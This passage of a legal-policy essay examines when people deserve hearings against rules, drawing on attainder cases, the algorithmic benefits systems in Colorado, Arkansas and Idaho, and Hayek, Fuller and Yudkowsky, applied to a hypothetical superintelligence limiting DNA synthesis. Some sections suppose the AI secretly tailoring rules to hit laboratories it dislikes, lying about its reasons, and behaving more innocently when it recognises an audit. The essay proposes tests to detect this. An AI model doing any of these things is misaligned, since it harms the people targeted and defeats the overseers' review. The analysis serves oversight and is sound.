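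Zoldan reads the case as depending on the county's knowledge that one person would be affected. Boochever's opinion is more cautious. It says the county undeniably knew how Harris was using the land, but a footnote adds that the court was not deciding whether that knowledge was required. Boochever gave more weight to the small number of people affected and to the order of events. The county had published a plan that would have left Harris alone, then made the change in response to a request about his business. Boochever also limited the ruling to the facts of the case.

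Other courts have refused hearings in cases that look at least as targeted. In *LC&S v. Warren County* (2001), the Seventh Circuit upheld a zoning amendment while accepting that the plaintiffs "were the target, and so far as appears the only target". In *Quivira Mining v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1989), the Tenth Circuit refused an individual hearing to the only company a rule affected. Zoldan thinks his approach would have made a hearing more likely in both cases.

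California courts have also given little weight to how many people a rule affects. In *Arnel Development v. Costa Mesa* (1980), neighbors who objected to a developer's proposal got voters to rezone the developer's land and two adjoining properties, 68 acres in all, for single-family homes. The developer argued that voters could not decide what was really an individual case. The Supreme Court of California held that zoning ordinances are legislative acts "whatever the size of parcel affected". This clear rule saves judges from guessing at motives, but it lets a majority single out one landowner by ordinance.

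The Supreme Court of Canada came closer to *Harris* in *Homex Realty v. Village of Wyoming* (1980). A developer and an Ontario village disagreed about who should pay for services to a group of building lots. The village council passed a by-law that stopped the developer from freely selling the lots individually, without giving it a hearing. The majority held that the developer should have had notice and a chance to respond, because the council had aimed the by-law at one owner in a particular dispute. But the majority let the by-law stand because the developer had behaved badly in trying to avoid the cost of the services.

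A council may also have a stake in the outcome. Mondaq's *why process matters reducing risk when passing municipal by laws* describes a Canadian city that passed a by-law closing a company's road access while one of the city's departments was acting as a developer. A judge struck down the by-law as unfair. The court of appeal restored it, although one appeal judge would have made the city start again because it had not kept its internal roles separate. An AI that writes rules for laboratories while running its own would have a similar conflict of interest.

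### Laws that single people out openly

Congress sometimes names the person a law is meant to affect. In 1974 it ordered the government to keep Richard Nixon's presidential papers and tapes, after he had made an agreement that would eventually have allowed the tapes to be destroyed. In *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977), the Supreme Court held that this law was not a bill of attainder. Congress could legitimately single Nixon out because other recent presidents' papers were already in libraries. A law that names someone is an attainder only if it also punishes that person. To decide whether this one did, the Court compared it with historical punishments, asked whether it served some other purpose, and looked for signs that Congress wanted to punish Nixon. It concluded that Congress had mainly wanted to preserve evidence and history.

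The statute in *Bank Markazi v. Peterson* (2016) was even more specific, because it identified the Iranian central bank's money by the number of a pending court case. The bank argued that Congress had taken over the judges' job. The Supreme Court disagreed because Congress had changed the law and left the trial court to apply it and decide who owned the money. In dissent, Chief Justice John Roberts imagined that your neighbor sues you over a fence and holds a letter about the boundary. He persuades the legislature to make the letter conclusive proof, in your case alone. A judge would still apply the new law, but the legislature would have decided who wins. Roberts's example is persuasive, since a hearing is of little use when the rule was written to produce a particular result.

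A 2025 law identified its targets less directly. The journalist Nate Raymond reported that it barred non-profit family planning providers from receiving money from Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, if they performed abortions and had received more than $800,000 from Medicaid in fiscal year 2023. That fiscal year had ended before Congress passed the law, so no other organization could cross the threshold. The trial judge held that the law was a bill of attainder designed to punish Planned Parenthood.

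In *Planned Parenthood Federation of America Inc. et al v. Kennedy et al* (2025), the First Circuit reversed her decision. Judge Gustavo Gelpí wrote that the provision "looks ahead" and imposes no penalty for past conduct (The Washington Times, 2025). He called punishment for past action "an intrinsic element" of a bill of attainder (Courthouse News). Providers could keep the money if they stopped performing abortions.

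The ban on attainders would therefore rarely restrain an AI whose job is to prevent epidemics, because the AI could describe nearly everything it does as prevention, often truthfully. The twelve laboratories under the foreseen ban would lose their machines because of what someone might later do with them. A court that followed the First Circuit would therefore probably find no punishment, even if the AI had chosen the limit to catch those laboratories. *Harris* and *Homex* would be more useful to the laboratories, because neither Harris nor the developer had to show that officials were punishing anyone.

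### Knowing whom a rule will hurt

A dentist knows that drilling will hurt but does not drill in order to hurt the patient. The Supreme Court drew this distinction between foreseen and intended effects in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a case about a hiring preference for veterans, nearly all of whom were men. It held that officials discriminate intentionally only if they act at least partly "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it.

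When human officials know whom a rule will affect, that knowledge is often good evidence of their intent. County officials planning for a hundred square miles have little reason to know what happens on one small lot, so it is suspicious if they know and then rezone that lot. Suppose that one in twenty narrow rules targets somebody, and that officials know who will be affected by 90 percent of those rules but only 5 percent of the others. Evidence that the officials knew then raises the probability that they were targeting someone from 5 percent to about 49 percent. A superintelligence might know who will be affected by all of its targeted rules and 99 percent of its innocent ones. The probability would then stay at about 5 percent, so a court could infer almost nothing about the superintelligence's intent from its knowledge.

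The AI's knowledge of whom a rule will affect cannot be enough by itself to require a hearing. If it were, the equipment ban would count as an individual measure as soon as the AI had the manufacturers' sales records, and so would a new speed limit if the AI could predict which drivers it would make late for work. Almost no rule would still be general. Perversely, people would also get less protection from an AI that never checked whom its rules would hurt. That would give the AI a reason not to check, although it should, because it may be able to spare some of those people.

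Intention is a better test because it concerns how the AI used what it knew, but someone has to establish what the AI intended. Harris had a letter as evidence, which he found at a county office. An AI might leave nothing comparable, and its own account of its reasons might be false, so the laboratories would need a test that did not rely on that account.

### Testing the AI's reasons

One test is whether the AI would have chosen the same limit without knowing who owned which machine. Reviewers cannot rerun a legislature's vote without that knowledge, but they might be able to run an AI again with different information. Removing only the laboratories' names would not be enough, because the AI could recognize them from their location or research. But removing everything about them would hide facts the AI needs, such as how much vaccine work depends on the machines.

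Reviewers could instead keep the machines the same and shuffle their owners. Suppose there are 400 laboratories with one machine each, and the AI bans the twelve most powerful machines. If its limit depends only on the machines, the limit will stay the same after every shuffle, and each laboratory will lose its machine in about 3 percent of shuffles. If the AI keeps changing the limit so that the twelve laboratories it originally affected lose their machines in 60 percent of shuffles, it is choosing the limit to catch them. The AI might reply that those laboratories are careless, which makes any machine they own more dangerous. That could be true, but each laboratory should then be able to dispute the charge.

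The shuffle works only if reviewers control the system and its data. The AI might also recognize the test and choose more innocently than it otherwise would. Outsiders who cannot rerun the AI could check whether the limit follows the stated aim, much as the Court did with the farmers' exemption in *Connolly*. Suppose machines become dangerous when they can assemble 5,000 letters of DNA. The twelve laboratories' machines can assemble 7,000 and thirty others can assemble 6,500, but the AI bans only those above 6,900. It should have to explain why it did not ban the other thirty.

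A rule that fits its stated purpose poorly might still have a good explanation. Modern courts let legislatures deal with a problem in stages, and in *Minnesota v. Clover Leaf Creamery* (1981) the Supreme Court upheld a ban on throwaway plastic milk containers although other throwaway containers remained legal. A poor fit is therefore a reason to ask questions, not proof of bad intent. When a superintelligence has made the rule, a good fit is even weaker evidence of good intent. Machines differ in speed, accuracy, the length of DNA they handle and many other ways, so there may be hundreds of sensible-looking limits, and the AI could search them all for one that happens to catch the laboratories it dislikes. County planners could try this too, but they would find far fewer options.

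The easiest test to apply is whether the rule would bind future cases. Alexi's *the common law right to a hearing* quotes the English judge Sir Robert Megarry, who stressed in the solicitors' fees case that officials would apply the new terms in "numberless cases in the future". Zoldan notes that American state courts often ask, similarly, whether other people could plausibly join the class later. The foreseen ban seems to pass because it would cover a thirteenth laboratory that bought such a machine. But if the only manufacturer has closed, the AI may know that there will never be a thirteenth. It could also raise the limit when a laboratory it favors wants a machine. The test is useful only if future buyers are likely and the AI cannot easily change the rule for them.

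Shuffling the owners is the best of these tests because it directly checks whether the owners' identities affected the choice. The other two would be useful when nobody can run the AI again, or when reviewers need a reason to investigate. If the evidence is still unclear, it would be sensible to hear the twelve laboratories anyway. At the earlier figure of $1,500 for a human hearing, twelve hearings would cost $18,000, which is probably less than a mistaken ban would cost any one laboratory. If delay is dangerous, the AI could suspend use of the machines until the hearings end.

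The AI could try to avoid this scrutiny by choosing a lower limit that also caught 200 laboratories it had nothing against, just as it could avoid hearings by making a measure broader. Shuffling the owners among the laboratories could still expose its purpose if the limit kept changing to catch the same twelve owners. The other 200 laboratories would face no individual accusation, but they would have good reason to demand a review of the ban itself.

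## Systems that make a rule and apply it in one step

A court can read the foreseen ban and compare its wording with its stated purpose. Each scientist learns her own purchase limit, but the rule that produced it may exist only inside the software, so a court may have no wording to compare.

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Danielle Citron described this problem in much simpler systems that American agencies used to decide on welfare benefits. She argued that hearings on individual cases and public comment on general rules each make up for the limits of the other. When software sets policy while deciding individual cases, agencies tend to provide neither protection properly. They do not publish the code for comment, because they regard it as a tool for applying existing rules. At a hearing, the official knows what the software produced but often not which rule it applied.

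When an AI makes a rule and applies it in one step, its operators could shield the rule from challenge. They could tell a chemist that she can't contest the formula at her hearing because it is general policy, and tell the public that there is no rule to comment on because the AI decides each case on its facts.

### Nine hundred wrong rules in Colorado

Citron's main example is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which calculated who qualified for food stamps, Medicaid and other aid. Programmers turned legal rules into code, and between September 2004 and April 2007 they put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law imposed. Newspapers reported the mistake, but the programmers took about two years to fix it. Another rule stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems,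 contrary to Colorado law. Other rules wrongly granted aid, such as one that gave food stamps to students who worked too few hours to qualify.

Caseworkers reviewed and approved the results, yet the system produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. Citron cites research showing that people rely on a computer's answer even when they suspect a malfunction. Some Colorado workers recognized the errors and entered invented data to make the system produce the right result. Officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for such workarounds. One family received 71 conflicting notices about its Medicaid in six months.

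Citron imagines a sixty-year-old woman who loses her apartment, spends two weeks at her sister's house and then lives on the street. Federal law counts her as homeless, which could increase her food stamps, but the system classifies her as not homeless. The caseworker may have misunderstood her stay with her sister, a mistake about her own circumstances that she could correct at a hearing. Or the programmers may have excluded everyone who had stayed with relatives, a new rule that the public had no chance to comment on. The system kept no record of its steps, so she cannot tell which happened or which protection to ask for.

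Calling the programmers' mistakes policymaking is a little odd, because Colorado had not chosen these rules. Many of them also broke existing law, so public comment could not have made those valid. The cancer patients needed the state to follow the law it already had. But a mistake in the code works just like a rule for the people it affects, because it applies to everyone in the same position until somebody finds it, whereas a caseworker who misreads a statute affects only her own clients.

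A superintelligence would presumably make fewer translation mistakes. It would still have to settle questions that its instructions left open, such as which purchases count as suspicious, and its answers would be policy even if it made no mistakes.

### Paying to examine the code

Experts who examined the code could tell the homeless woman why the system had rejected her. Citron thinks a court applying the *Mathews* test would probably not require this examination, because the experts would cost far more than she stood to gain. But once the experts find a mistake, programmers can correct it for every future case at almost no extra cost. A court that considers only one person's case therefore counts the whole cost of the examination but only a tiny part of the benefit.

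The number of people did not matter in the earlier calculation about hearings, because each extra person needed another hearing. It does matter here. If the examination costs *F* and the system decides *N* people's cases, it is worth doing if

*N* × (*p* − *q*) × *L* > *F*,

where *p* and *q* are the shares of wrong decisions before and after the correction and *L* is the loss from each one. Suppose experts charge $200,000 and find a mistake that costs one person in a hundred $1,000 a year. For any one of those people, the examination costs 200 times what she would gain in a year. If the system covers 100,000 people, the correction saves 1,000 of them $1,000 each, or $1 million a year. With these figures the examination pays for itself within a year once the system covers more than 20,000 people.

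When the process is an expert examination of the code, a large number of affected people is a reason to provide more of it, although Holmes treated large numbers as a reason to provide less process. The calculation assumes that the code stays the same after the experts examine it. If an AI rewrote its formula every month, the experts would have to start again each time, and each examination would cost $200,000 and save people about $83,000.

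### Arkansas: the same formula, adopted properly

Two lawsuits over care for people with disabilities show what each kind of protection can do. In Arkansas, a Medicaid program pays for attendants who help people with severe disabilities eat, dress and bathe. For about 17 years, nurses assessed each person and used their judgment to set the hours of care, commonly up to 56 a week. In 2016 the state switched to software that placed each person in a tier with a fixed number of hours, which the nurses could not change.

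According to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*, the people who sued said the change had cut their hours by an average of 43 percent. A cut of that size would reduce eight hours of help a day to about four and a half. A case summary by the legal research service Midpage (2017) lists people who went without food, stayed in soiled clothing or faced a greater risk of falling.

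The plaintiffs relied on Arkansas's rulemaking law. They said the state's published notice of changes to the program did not mention the new method of setting hours. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court agreed that they would probably win on this point and upheld a temporary order protecting them. In May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the state from using the formula until it had properly adopted rules allowing it, as reported in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018).

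The same week, a legislative panel approved an emergency rule that brought the formula back. Arkansas allows such rules without public notice when there is an imminent danger to public health, safety or welfare. The department argued that Griffen's order had created the emergency, because the department could no longer assess anyone's needs. The plaintiffs' lawyer replied that nurses could go back to using their judgment. Griffen suspended the rule and held the department in contempt, but in April 2019 the Arkansas Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding by five votes to two. The majority held that the department had done what Griffen asked by adopting the emergency rule. Chief Justice Dan Kemp, dissenting, thought the department had evaded Griffen's order.

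By then, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported, the department had invited public comments, held five hearings around the state and adopted the formula as a permanent rule. Griffen lifted his ban in October 2018, and the following January the department replaced the formula with another method. About 30 people then told Legal Aid that they had lost their place in the program.

The rulemaking claim let the plaintiffs challenge the formula without first proving that any one person's hours were wrong, and it forced the state to defend the formula in public. But it gave the judge no power over what the formula did, so the state could adopt the same one again after hearing objections. The ban also caused delays. When it ended, almost 2,400 applications were waiting and more than 2,800 people were overdue for their annual assessment.

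### Idaho: a budget for each person

The Idaho case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, concerned the budget tool that Rane uses as an example. The tool set a yearly limit on Medicaid spending for each of about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities, who were in a program that let them live at home or in the community instead of in an institution.

According to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), an assessor visited the person, filled in a form of about six pages on needs such as feeding and mobility, and entered the answers into software that started with a fixed dollar amount and added or subtracted money for each answer. For a plaintiff known as K.C., the software started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and continued through the rest of the form.

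The unexplained cuts that Rane describes began in July 2011, when the state changed the starting amount and the weights, according to Midpage (2015). The plaintiffs alleged cuts of up to 42 percent in a complaint published by the ACLU of Idaho (2019), whose lawyers represented them. The state at first refused to reveal its formula, calling it a trade secret.

The court restored the old budgets while the case continued. In 2016 Chief Judge B. Lynn Winmill found that the appeal process violated due process at almost every stage. Managers could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it, but nobody had defined those words in writing, and managers did not have to explain a refusal. A hearing officer could send the case back but could not change the budget. The state kept the assessment booklet out of hearings because a publisher owned the copyright. Without the booklet,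 people could not prove the errors that mattered most, since a few points in it could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Many participants could not read the notices without help, and almost 39 percent had no legal guardian or conservator.

Winmill then held that the tool itself was unreliable enough to deprive people of property arbitrarily. Staff had once reconsidered budgets by hand and raised 62 percent of those they looked at, but the state ended this practice. That figure probably overstates how often the tool was wrong, since people with good reasons were more likely to ask. Still, the state had never checked how many people received too little. The state pointed out that the average participant used less than the budget allowed, and Winmill answered that "averages do not negate specifics".

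He gave the state 90 days to produce four plans. The state had to let people use the booklet in appeals, make sure each person had a competent helper, define "health and safety", and improve the tool and test it regularly. Under a partial settlement, the state also agreed to make its formula and data public.

The Idaho plaintiffs, relying on due process, thus got further in challenging their state's formula than the Arkansas plaintiffs did with rulemaking law, although due process is supposed to protect individuals and rulemaking law is supposed to govern general policy. They could do so because they sued as a group, obtained the formula and hired an expert. Winmill awarded them $400,234 in legal fees for the case up to that point, or about $111 for each participant. Nobody would have spent $400,234 to correct one budget, which is good evidence for Citron's criticism of *Mathews*.

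The judge could reject the formula but was in no position to design a good replacement, so he told the two sides to work one out together. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, updated in November 2025, the ACLU of Idaho complained that the state still had no fair replacement, even though the court had appointed a special master in 2024 to speed things up. The ruling also did not decide how generous Idaho should be. Winmill refused to hold that disability law prohibited every cut made for budgetary reasons, because the state could not simply ignore its budget.

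Both states needed public hearings on the rule as well as letters explaining each person's result. K.C. would not have learned from five public hearings in Idaho why her budget had changed or whether the assessor had scored her correctly. With better letters, people in Arkansas would have known exactly which tier they were in, but this would have helped little if they thought the hours for that tier were too low.

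### Can existing law cope?

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, is more optimistic than Citron. He expects agencies to use AI both to decide individual claims, which he calls algorithmic adjudication, and to make general rules, which he calls robotic rulemaking. He thinks existing administrative law can accommodate both, as long as agencies design their systems responsibly and test them.

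Coglianese mainly argues that the law has never required complete explanations. If an inspector fines a food company for keeping meat too warm, she has to show that her thermometer is accurate, but not explain how it works. Similarly, an agency could describe an AI's purpose and data and show in tests that it does at least as well as the officials it replaces. Those officials may set a low standard. A 2011 study found that in one Social Security office, some judges granted fewer than 10 percent of disability claims and others more than 90 percent. Coglianese also argues that an agency has to state its goals precisely before an AI can pursue them, which could make it easier to tell whether the agency is doing what the legislature asked.

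*K.W. v. Armstrong* partly supports him, because a court using ordinary due process law struck down a tool that the state had not tested. But the thermometer comparison is limited, because anyone can check a thermometer in ice water, while outbreaks are too rare to check an AI's estimate that a particular chemist has a one in 10,000 chance of starting one. A thermometer also only measures the temperature, and somebody else decides how warm is too warm. Under the individual limits, the AI both estimates the risk and decides how much risk is too much, so an accurate estimate would justify only part of its decision.

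Coglianese accepts that accuracy is not enough. He wants agencies to give people someone who will listen to them, and he prefers a right to human empathy over a right to a human decision. This would have helped many people in Idaho, but only if the listener had the power to correct the budget.

### Governments start to draft with AI

Governments have begun using AI to write and repeal general rules. In July 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, had built a tool to search about 200,000 federal regulations for ones that no statute required. The office planned to eliminate half of all federal regulations by January 2026. The tool had reviewed 1,083 sections of the housing department's regulations in less than two weeks, and an employee there said it had made several errors. Also in July 2025, Virginia's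 governor ordered an AI review of his state's regulations. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the federal transportation department planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used AI to draft an aviation rule.

These systems don't make a rule and apply it in one step. Officials still have to adopt the rule, and the result is a text that people can read. An agency normally has to use notice and comment to repeal a rule as well as to make one. But in April 2025, President Trump told agencies to skip notice and comment when repealing rules they considered unlawful, where they could rely on the "good cause" exception. As in Arkansas, an exception meant for unusual situations can become a convenient way to avoid public comment.

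Even if agencies never use the exception and the public has a right to comment on every change, these tools could work so fast that people have no time to comment. Someone who spent an hour on each of the housing department's 1,083 sections would need about 27 forty-hour weeks to review them all.

### A different command for each person

Some legal scholars want to replace many general rules with individual instructions. Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett made the case in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017). A speed limit is clear but crude, because it treats a good driver on an empty road like a bad one in fog. A duty to "drive safely" can account for these differences, but a driver may not find out what it requires until she is in court. Casey and Niblett expect software to combine the advantages of both. A legislature would choose an objective, such as a balance between accidents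 and travel time, and the software would tell each driver how fast she may go at that moment. They call these instructions microdirectives.

In *Personalized Law* (2021), Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat consider how laws could vary with people's characteristics as well as their situation. For example, a driver with a high risk of accidents might get a lower speed limit, and a highly skilled doctor might have to meet a higher standard of care. Supporters can argue that everybody is still equal before the law, because the software pursues the same objective for all of them.

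That answers the charge of favoritism only if the objective really explains the differences. Under a uniform rule, people with little influence can also benefit from the complaints of people with more, as the Bi-Metallic company could in Denver, but individual limits remove that benefit. The AI could let a famous professor buy everything she wants, so that she has no reason to complain, and an unknown technician might not know that thousands of others had limits as low as his. Voters could therefore find it harder to resist personalised commands than a uniform rule, even if they had full power to replace the AI.

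### The individual limits in numbers

Suppose the AI's objective is to allow as much research as possible while keeping the risk of an engineered outbreak below a fixed level. Its formula lets everyone buy 100,000 letters of DNA a month. It adds 50,000 for an approved medical project and subtracts 30,000 for each past order that matches part of a restricted virus. A chemist with one such project and two matching orders gets

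100,000 + 50,000 − (2 × 30,000) = 90,000 letters.

If one of the matching orders was another chemist's, her limit should be 120,000, and she could correct the error at a hearing. Whether 30,000 is the right deduction is a general question.

Her second match is harder to classify. Suppose the fragment she ordered appears in both the restricted virus and a harmless one. If the AI should not count such fragments, her limit should be 150,000. The AI's matching method is a general rule, like the ones Colorado's programmers wrote, but she may be the first to notice the problem because she knows why she ordered the fragment. People who read the formula before it took effect could easily have missed it. We can use the distinction between general and individual facts to determine who should decide whether such fragments count, but not to predict who will notice the question.

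The AI might also limit how much everyone can buy in total. If a new hospital then needed a large supply, the chemist's limit could fall from 120,000 to 110,000 although nothing about her had changed. Proving at a hearing that every fact in her file was correct would make no difference. If she persuaded the AI to raise her limit anyway, other people's limits would have to fall slightly, and they would have had no chance to object. Denver had a similar problem. The owners on Eighth Avenue shared a fixed bill, so a lower charge for one lot meant higher charges for the rest. The city collected the complaints first and decided them together. An AI could do the same, with a monthly deadline for complaints.

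A real system might have no single figure like 30,000 for anyone to dispute. If the AI learned from data, the effect of one suspicious order could depend on everything else in the person's file. Reviewers could remove the order from the chemist's file and show her how much it had lowered her limit. The public would still not know how the AI treats such orders in general, because the same order might lower someone else's limit twice as much or not at all.

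### Should such a system owe both kinds of process?

The two lawsuits are a good reason to give people both a say in the formula and a hearing on their own data. With only one of these, people could not correct some of the mistakes that harm them. Requiring both would also stop the AI's operators from telling every complainant that she has chosen the wrong procedure.

One objection is that an AI that had to invite comments on every change to its formula could not respond quickly to a new virus, and it might need to recalculate the limits every day. But the public could comment on the objective, the kinds of data and a range for each figure, and the AI could then make changes within that range without asking again. A range of 20,000 to 40,000 letters for the deduction would leave the AI some freedom, while a range of zero to 100,000 would mean the comments had settled very little.

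Whether the AI should keep its formula secret is a harder question, because a would-be attacker who can read it can work out how many suspicious orders she can place without triggering it, or divide them among her friends. Citron describes a similar argument about the No Fly list, the government's list of people it will not let board an aircraft. Officials refuse to say who is on the list so that those people cannot evade it. Yet more than half of the tens of thousands of matches that officials received between 2003 and January 2006 were misidentifications. Citron mentions a proposal for an independent board with security clearance, which could check how often the system was wrong without publishing how it worked.

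Such a board would be useful, but the chemist would still need to know which orders had counted against her. Once the AI tells people this, a simple formula will not stay secret for long. The one above contains only three figures, so three people with suitably different records could work out all three figures by comparing their notices. The AI could keep a more complicated formula secret, but it would also make each person's notice harder to use. A real chance to answer probably requires some loss of secrecy. If that loss would be too dangerous, the operators should have to justify the secrecy openly instead of presenting it as a technical detail.

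A third objection is that people would argue about the same policy twice, first in their comments and again at their hearings. A reviewer can easily prevent this. Once the public has commented on the deduction of 30,000, the reviewer can refuse to reopen the question for one chemist, much as disability officials could rely on their grid of jobs. However, the reviewer should first check that the software uses the figure people commented on, because in Colorado the code often differed from the published rules.

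The objections justify limiting each kind of process, but not dropping either one. The two processes also need to be connected. If the chemist shows that the AI should not count the shared fragment, the AI can find everyone else who bought it and raise their limits the same day, whether or not they complained. If there were 40,000 such buyers, her hearing would have changed the rule for all of them, and scientists who think the fragment is dangerous should be able to say so before the new limits take effect.

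## Whether general rules interfere less with people's lives

Some people think a superintelligent AI should mostly set general rules and let people live under them as they choose. They would dislike an AI calculating a separate limit for every chemist in the country more than a ban on everyone's machines, because the separate limits interfere with each chemist personally. If they are right, people under a general measure may need less protection because it interferes less with their lives. Neither Denver opinion gives this reason for the courts' distinction.

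### A gift of $250

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of superintelligence, argued for general rules in *Free to Optimize* (2009). He begins with legal precedent. He once thought it absurd for judges to bind themselves to the decisions of earlier judges who knew less, since no engineer would treat an old design that way. He changed his mind when he learned that following precedent makes law predictable, so people can sign contracts and make other choices knowing the legal consequences. On this view, the law provides stable conditions in which people can improve their own lives, rather than trying to make the world perfect.

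He then considers how a far more intelligent agent could help people without taking over. Human helpers cannot foresee everything that will follow from a person's choices, so the person still has plenty to decide, but a superintelligence might leave them nothing to decide. Its help could be so strong that the result no longer depended on what the person did, or so reliable that the person stopped trying, as some heirs to large trust funds do.

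Suppose an AI wants a man to have at least $1 million and predicts that he will earn $999,750 by himself. It gives him $250. This looks like very little help, since he earned 99.975 percent of the money. But if the AI had predicted that he would do nothing, it would have given him the whole million. A second AI gives him $1 million regardless of what he will earn. He earns the same $999,750 and ends up with $1,999,750. Yudkowsky suggests that the second AI interfered less, although it gave him 4,000 times as much. If the man earns *x* dollars, he ends up with

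- the larger of *x* and 1,000,000 under the first AI, and
- 1,000,000 + *x* under the second.

Under the first AI, his work doesn't change his wealth until he earns more than a million, whereas under the second, every dollar he earns makes him a dollar richer.

The AI decided how much to give the man with the $250 by predicting how much he would work. If he had been the kind of person who would stop, it would have given him more. This is a response to the objection that he did have to work, because he would have had only $250 if he had stopped once the AI had paid him and left.

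Yudkowsky himself raises a harder problem, which is that the second AI might have given the man $1 million because it had calculated that this would bring him to exactly $1,999,750. The same payment that seemed harmless would then have controlled the result as tightly as the first AI did. One of his readers suggested asking what the AI would have done if the man had worked more or less. This test is clearer, and reviewers could apply it by running the AI again with different information, much as they could shuffle the owners of synthesisers.

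The test also shows that generality is not quite what matters. General rules often let people's own choices determine how they do, but some don't. If Congress passed a statute that brought everyone's income up to $1 million, the rule would be perfectly general, but it would make work financially pointless for anyone who earned less. Conversely, an AI could give one named man a fixed sum and then leave him alone, and his own choices would still affect how he does.

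Yudkowsky proposes that a superintelligence improve the rules by which the world works and keep them stable and simple enough for people to use. He points out that people pray to gods for favors but not to gravity, because they know that gravity doesn't adapt to anyone's needs. Instead, they learn how it works and build airplanes. He writes that his proposal "may or may not be the best way of helping". An earlier essay, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), suggested a small set of background rules that people could learn in a reasonable time, more like the behavior of nature than legal regulations. His example of an existing background rule, which he would like to change, is that people grow old and die.

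The equipment ban is not such a rule, since inspectors would have to enforce it. A closer equivalent would be synthesisers that cannot assemble dangerous viruses. Researchers could use them for everything else without asking permission, so this would probably interfere with their work less than either the laboratory order or the ban. But it is much harder to state which sequences are dangerous than to state how gravity works. One reader of *Free to Optimize* objected that the improved rules people want might be too complicated to apply without intelligence, which would put people back under the control of an alien mind.

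### A rule-maker who knows everyone

The economist Friedrich Hayek had made a similar case against central economic planning in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). He compared general rules to signposts, which are useful to travelers wherever they are going, and central planning to orders that tell people which road to take. He argued that individuals know their own circumstances best but cannot plan unless they can predict what the government will do. An official who decides each case on the circumstances of the moment may decide well, but nobody can predict his decisions.

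The individual limits would cause this problem. A chemist planning an eighteen-month experiment needs to know that she can buy 120,000 letters of DNA each month. She can't know this if the AI recalculates her limit whenever other laboratories change their orders. She might prefer the equipment ban because, although she would lose her machine, she could sign a contract with a commercial supplier and start work.

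Hayek's other argument depends on the rule-maker's ignorance. If officials can foresee exactly how each option will affect particular people, they choose who gains and who loses when they choose an option. They can be impartial only about effects they cannot foresee. Hayek returned to this point in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), where he wrote that laws rather than men rule because "the lawgiver does not know the particular cases to which his rules will apply" (reprinted in DBx, *Quotation of the Day*, 2024).

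A superintelligence may know nearly all the cases a rule will apply to before it writes the rule. Taken literally, Hayek's argument would then count against everything the superintelligence did, including rules that name nobody. Hayek accepted this for an imaginary world in which officials foresee everything. He thought the state in such a world could hardly act and remain impartial.

It seems too strict to require that lawmakers not know how a rule will affect particular people. Hayek allowed building regulations and factory laws, even though officials know some of their immediate effects on individuals. He asked only that such laws be meant to last and that officials not use them to favor or harm anyone in particular. A superintelligence could meet that standard if it ignored what it knew about individual owners, but somebody would have to check that it had. Nobody had to check this for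 a legislator in 1944, because he could not have known how a general law would affect each of millions of people.

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller approached general rules by asking how an attempt to make law can fail. His book *The Morality of Law* describes eight ways, using the story of an inept king called Rex. According to *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008), a summary of the story, a ruler can make no rules and decide each case as it comes. He can also keep his rules secret, apply them to the past, or make them impossible to understand. The rules may contradict one another, demand what people cannot do, or change too often for anyone to adjust to them. Officials may also not follow the announced rules. Colorado's benefits system had this last fault, because its code did not match the published law.

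Fuller thought these faults were insulting as well as inefficient. A government that punishes someone under a secret rule, or orders her to do the impossible, shows that it does not care about her ability to run her own life. But he did not think general rules suited every task of government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) adds that law cannot work without some orders to particular people, and that philosophers usually require only that open and fairly stable general rules guide those orders. The laboratory order could meet this standard if the AI had published a rule about suspicious purchases and followed it.

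The encyclopedia also describes the rule of law as binding rulers as well as the people they rule. A Colorado tax commissioner who owned a house in Denver would have had to pay the higher tax on it. The AI owns no synthesiser and will never need a vaccine, so it loses nothing if its ban is too harsh. If nobody else had power over the AI, the stability that Hayek and Fuller wanted would also depend on its decision to keep the rule.

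### General rules that nobody can use

A superintelligence could repeat several of Rex's mistakes while writing rules for everybody. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) warns that AI systems may make rules so quickly that people do not know what the law is at a given time. They may reason in ways that humans cannot follow, so that nobody can work out what a decision requires. They may also demand too much. For example, a laboratory manager might have to guard against thousands of separate risks that only another AI could track. Rules that adapt in real time would be neither general nor public, and Kolt argues that they would be arbitrary power rather than law.

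These are predictions, and Kolt accepts that AI might instead make the law more consistent. Human law is also a low standard for comparison. Yudkowsky complains that no one person can know all the regulations in a modern legal system. A superintelligence might write shorter rules than any legislature and explain them better. But a general rule that nobody could understand or plan around would lack the main advantage that Yudkowsky and Hayek saw in general rules.

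Better enforcement could also make a general rule interfere more with people's lives. Officials now detect only some violations. Kolt expects that AI systems could detect and punish even the smallest violations, which would prevent people from resisting unjust laws by openly breaking them. People who wanted to challenge a law might be punished before a court had heard their argument.

A rule that worked like a law of nature would interfere more than an ordinary ban, because nobody could disobey it. Suppose no synthesiser can assemble a certain viral fragment, and a scientist believes she needs it to save her patients. Under an ordinary ban, she could make the fragment, admit it and argue that the law was wrong. With these machines, she could only ask the AI to change them.

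### Mistakes that reach everyone

Suppose an AI issues orders against 1,000 people, and each order has an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong. On average, 50 people receive a mistaken order, and the number will hardly ever exceed 75. If the AI instead makes one rule for the same 1,000 people, also with a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the average is still 50, but there is a 5 percent chance that a mistake affects all of them and a 95 percent chance that there is no mistake.

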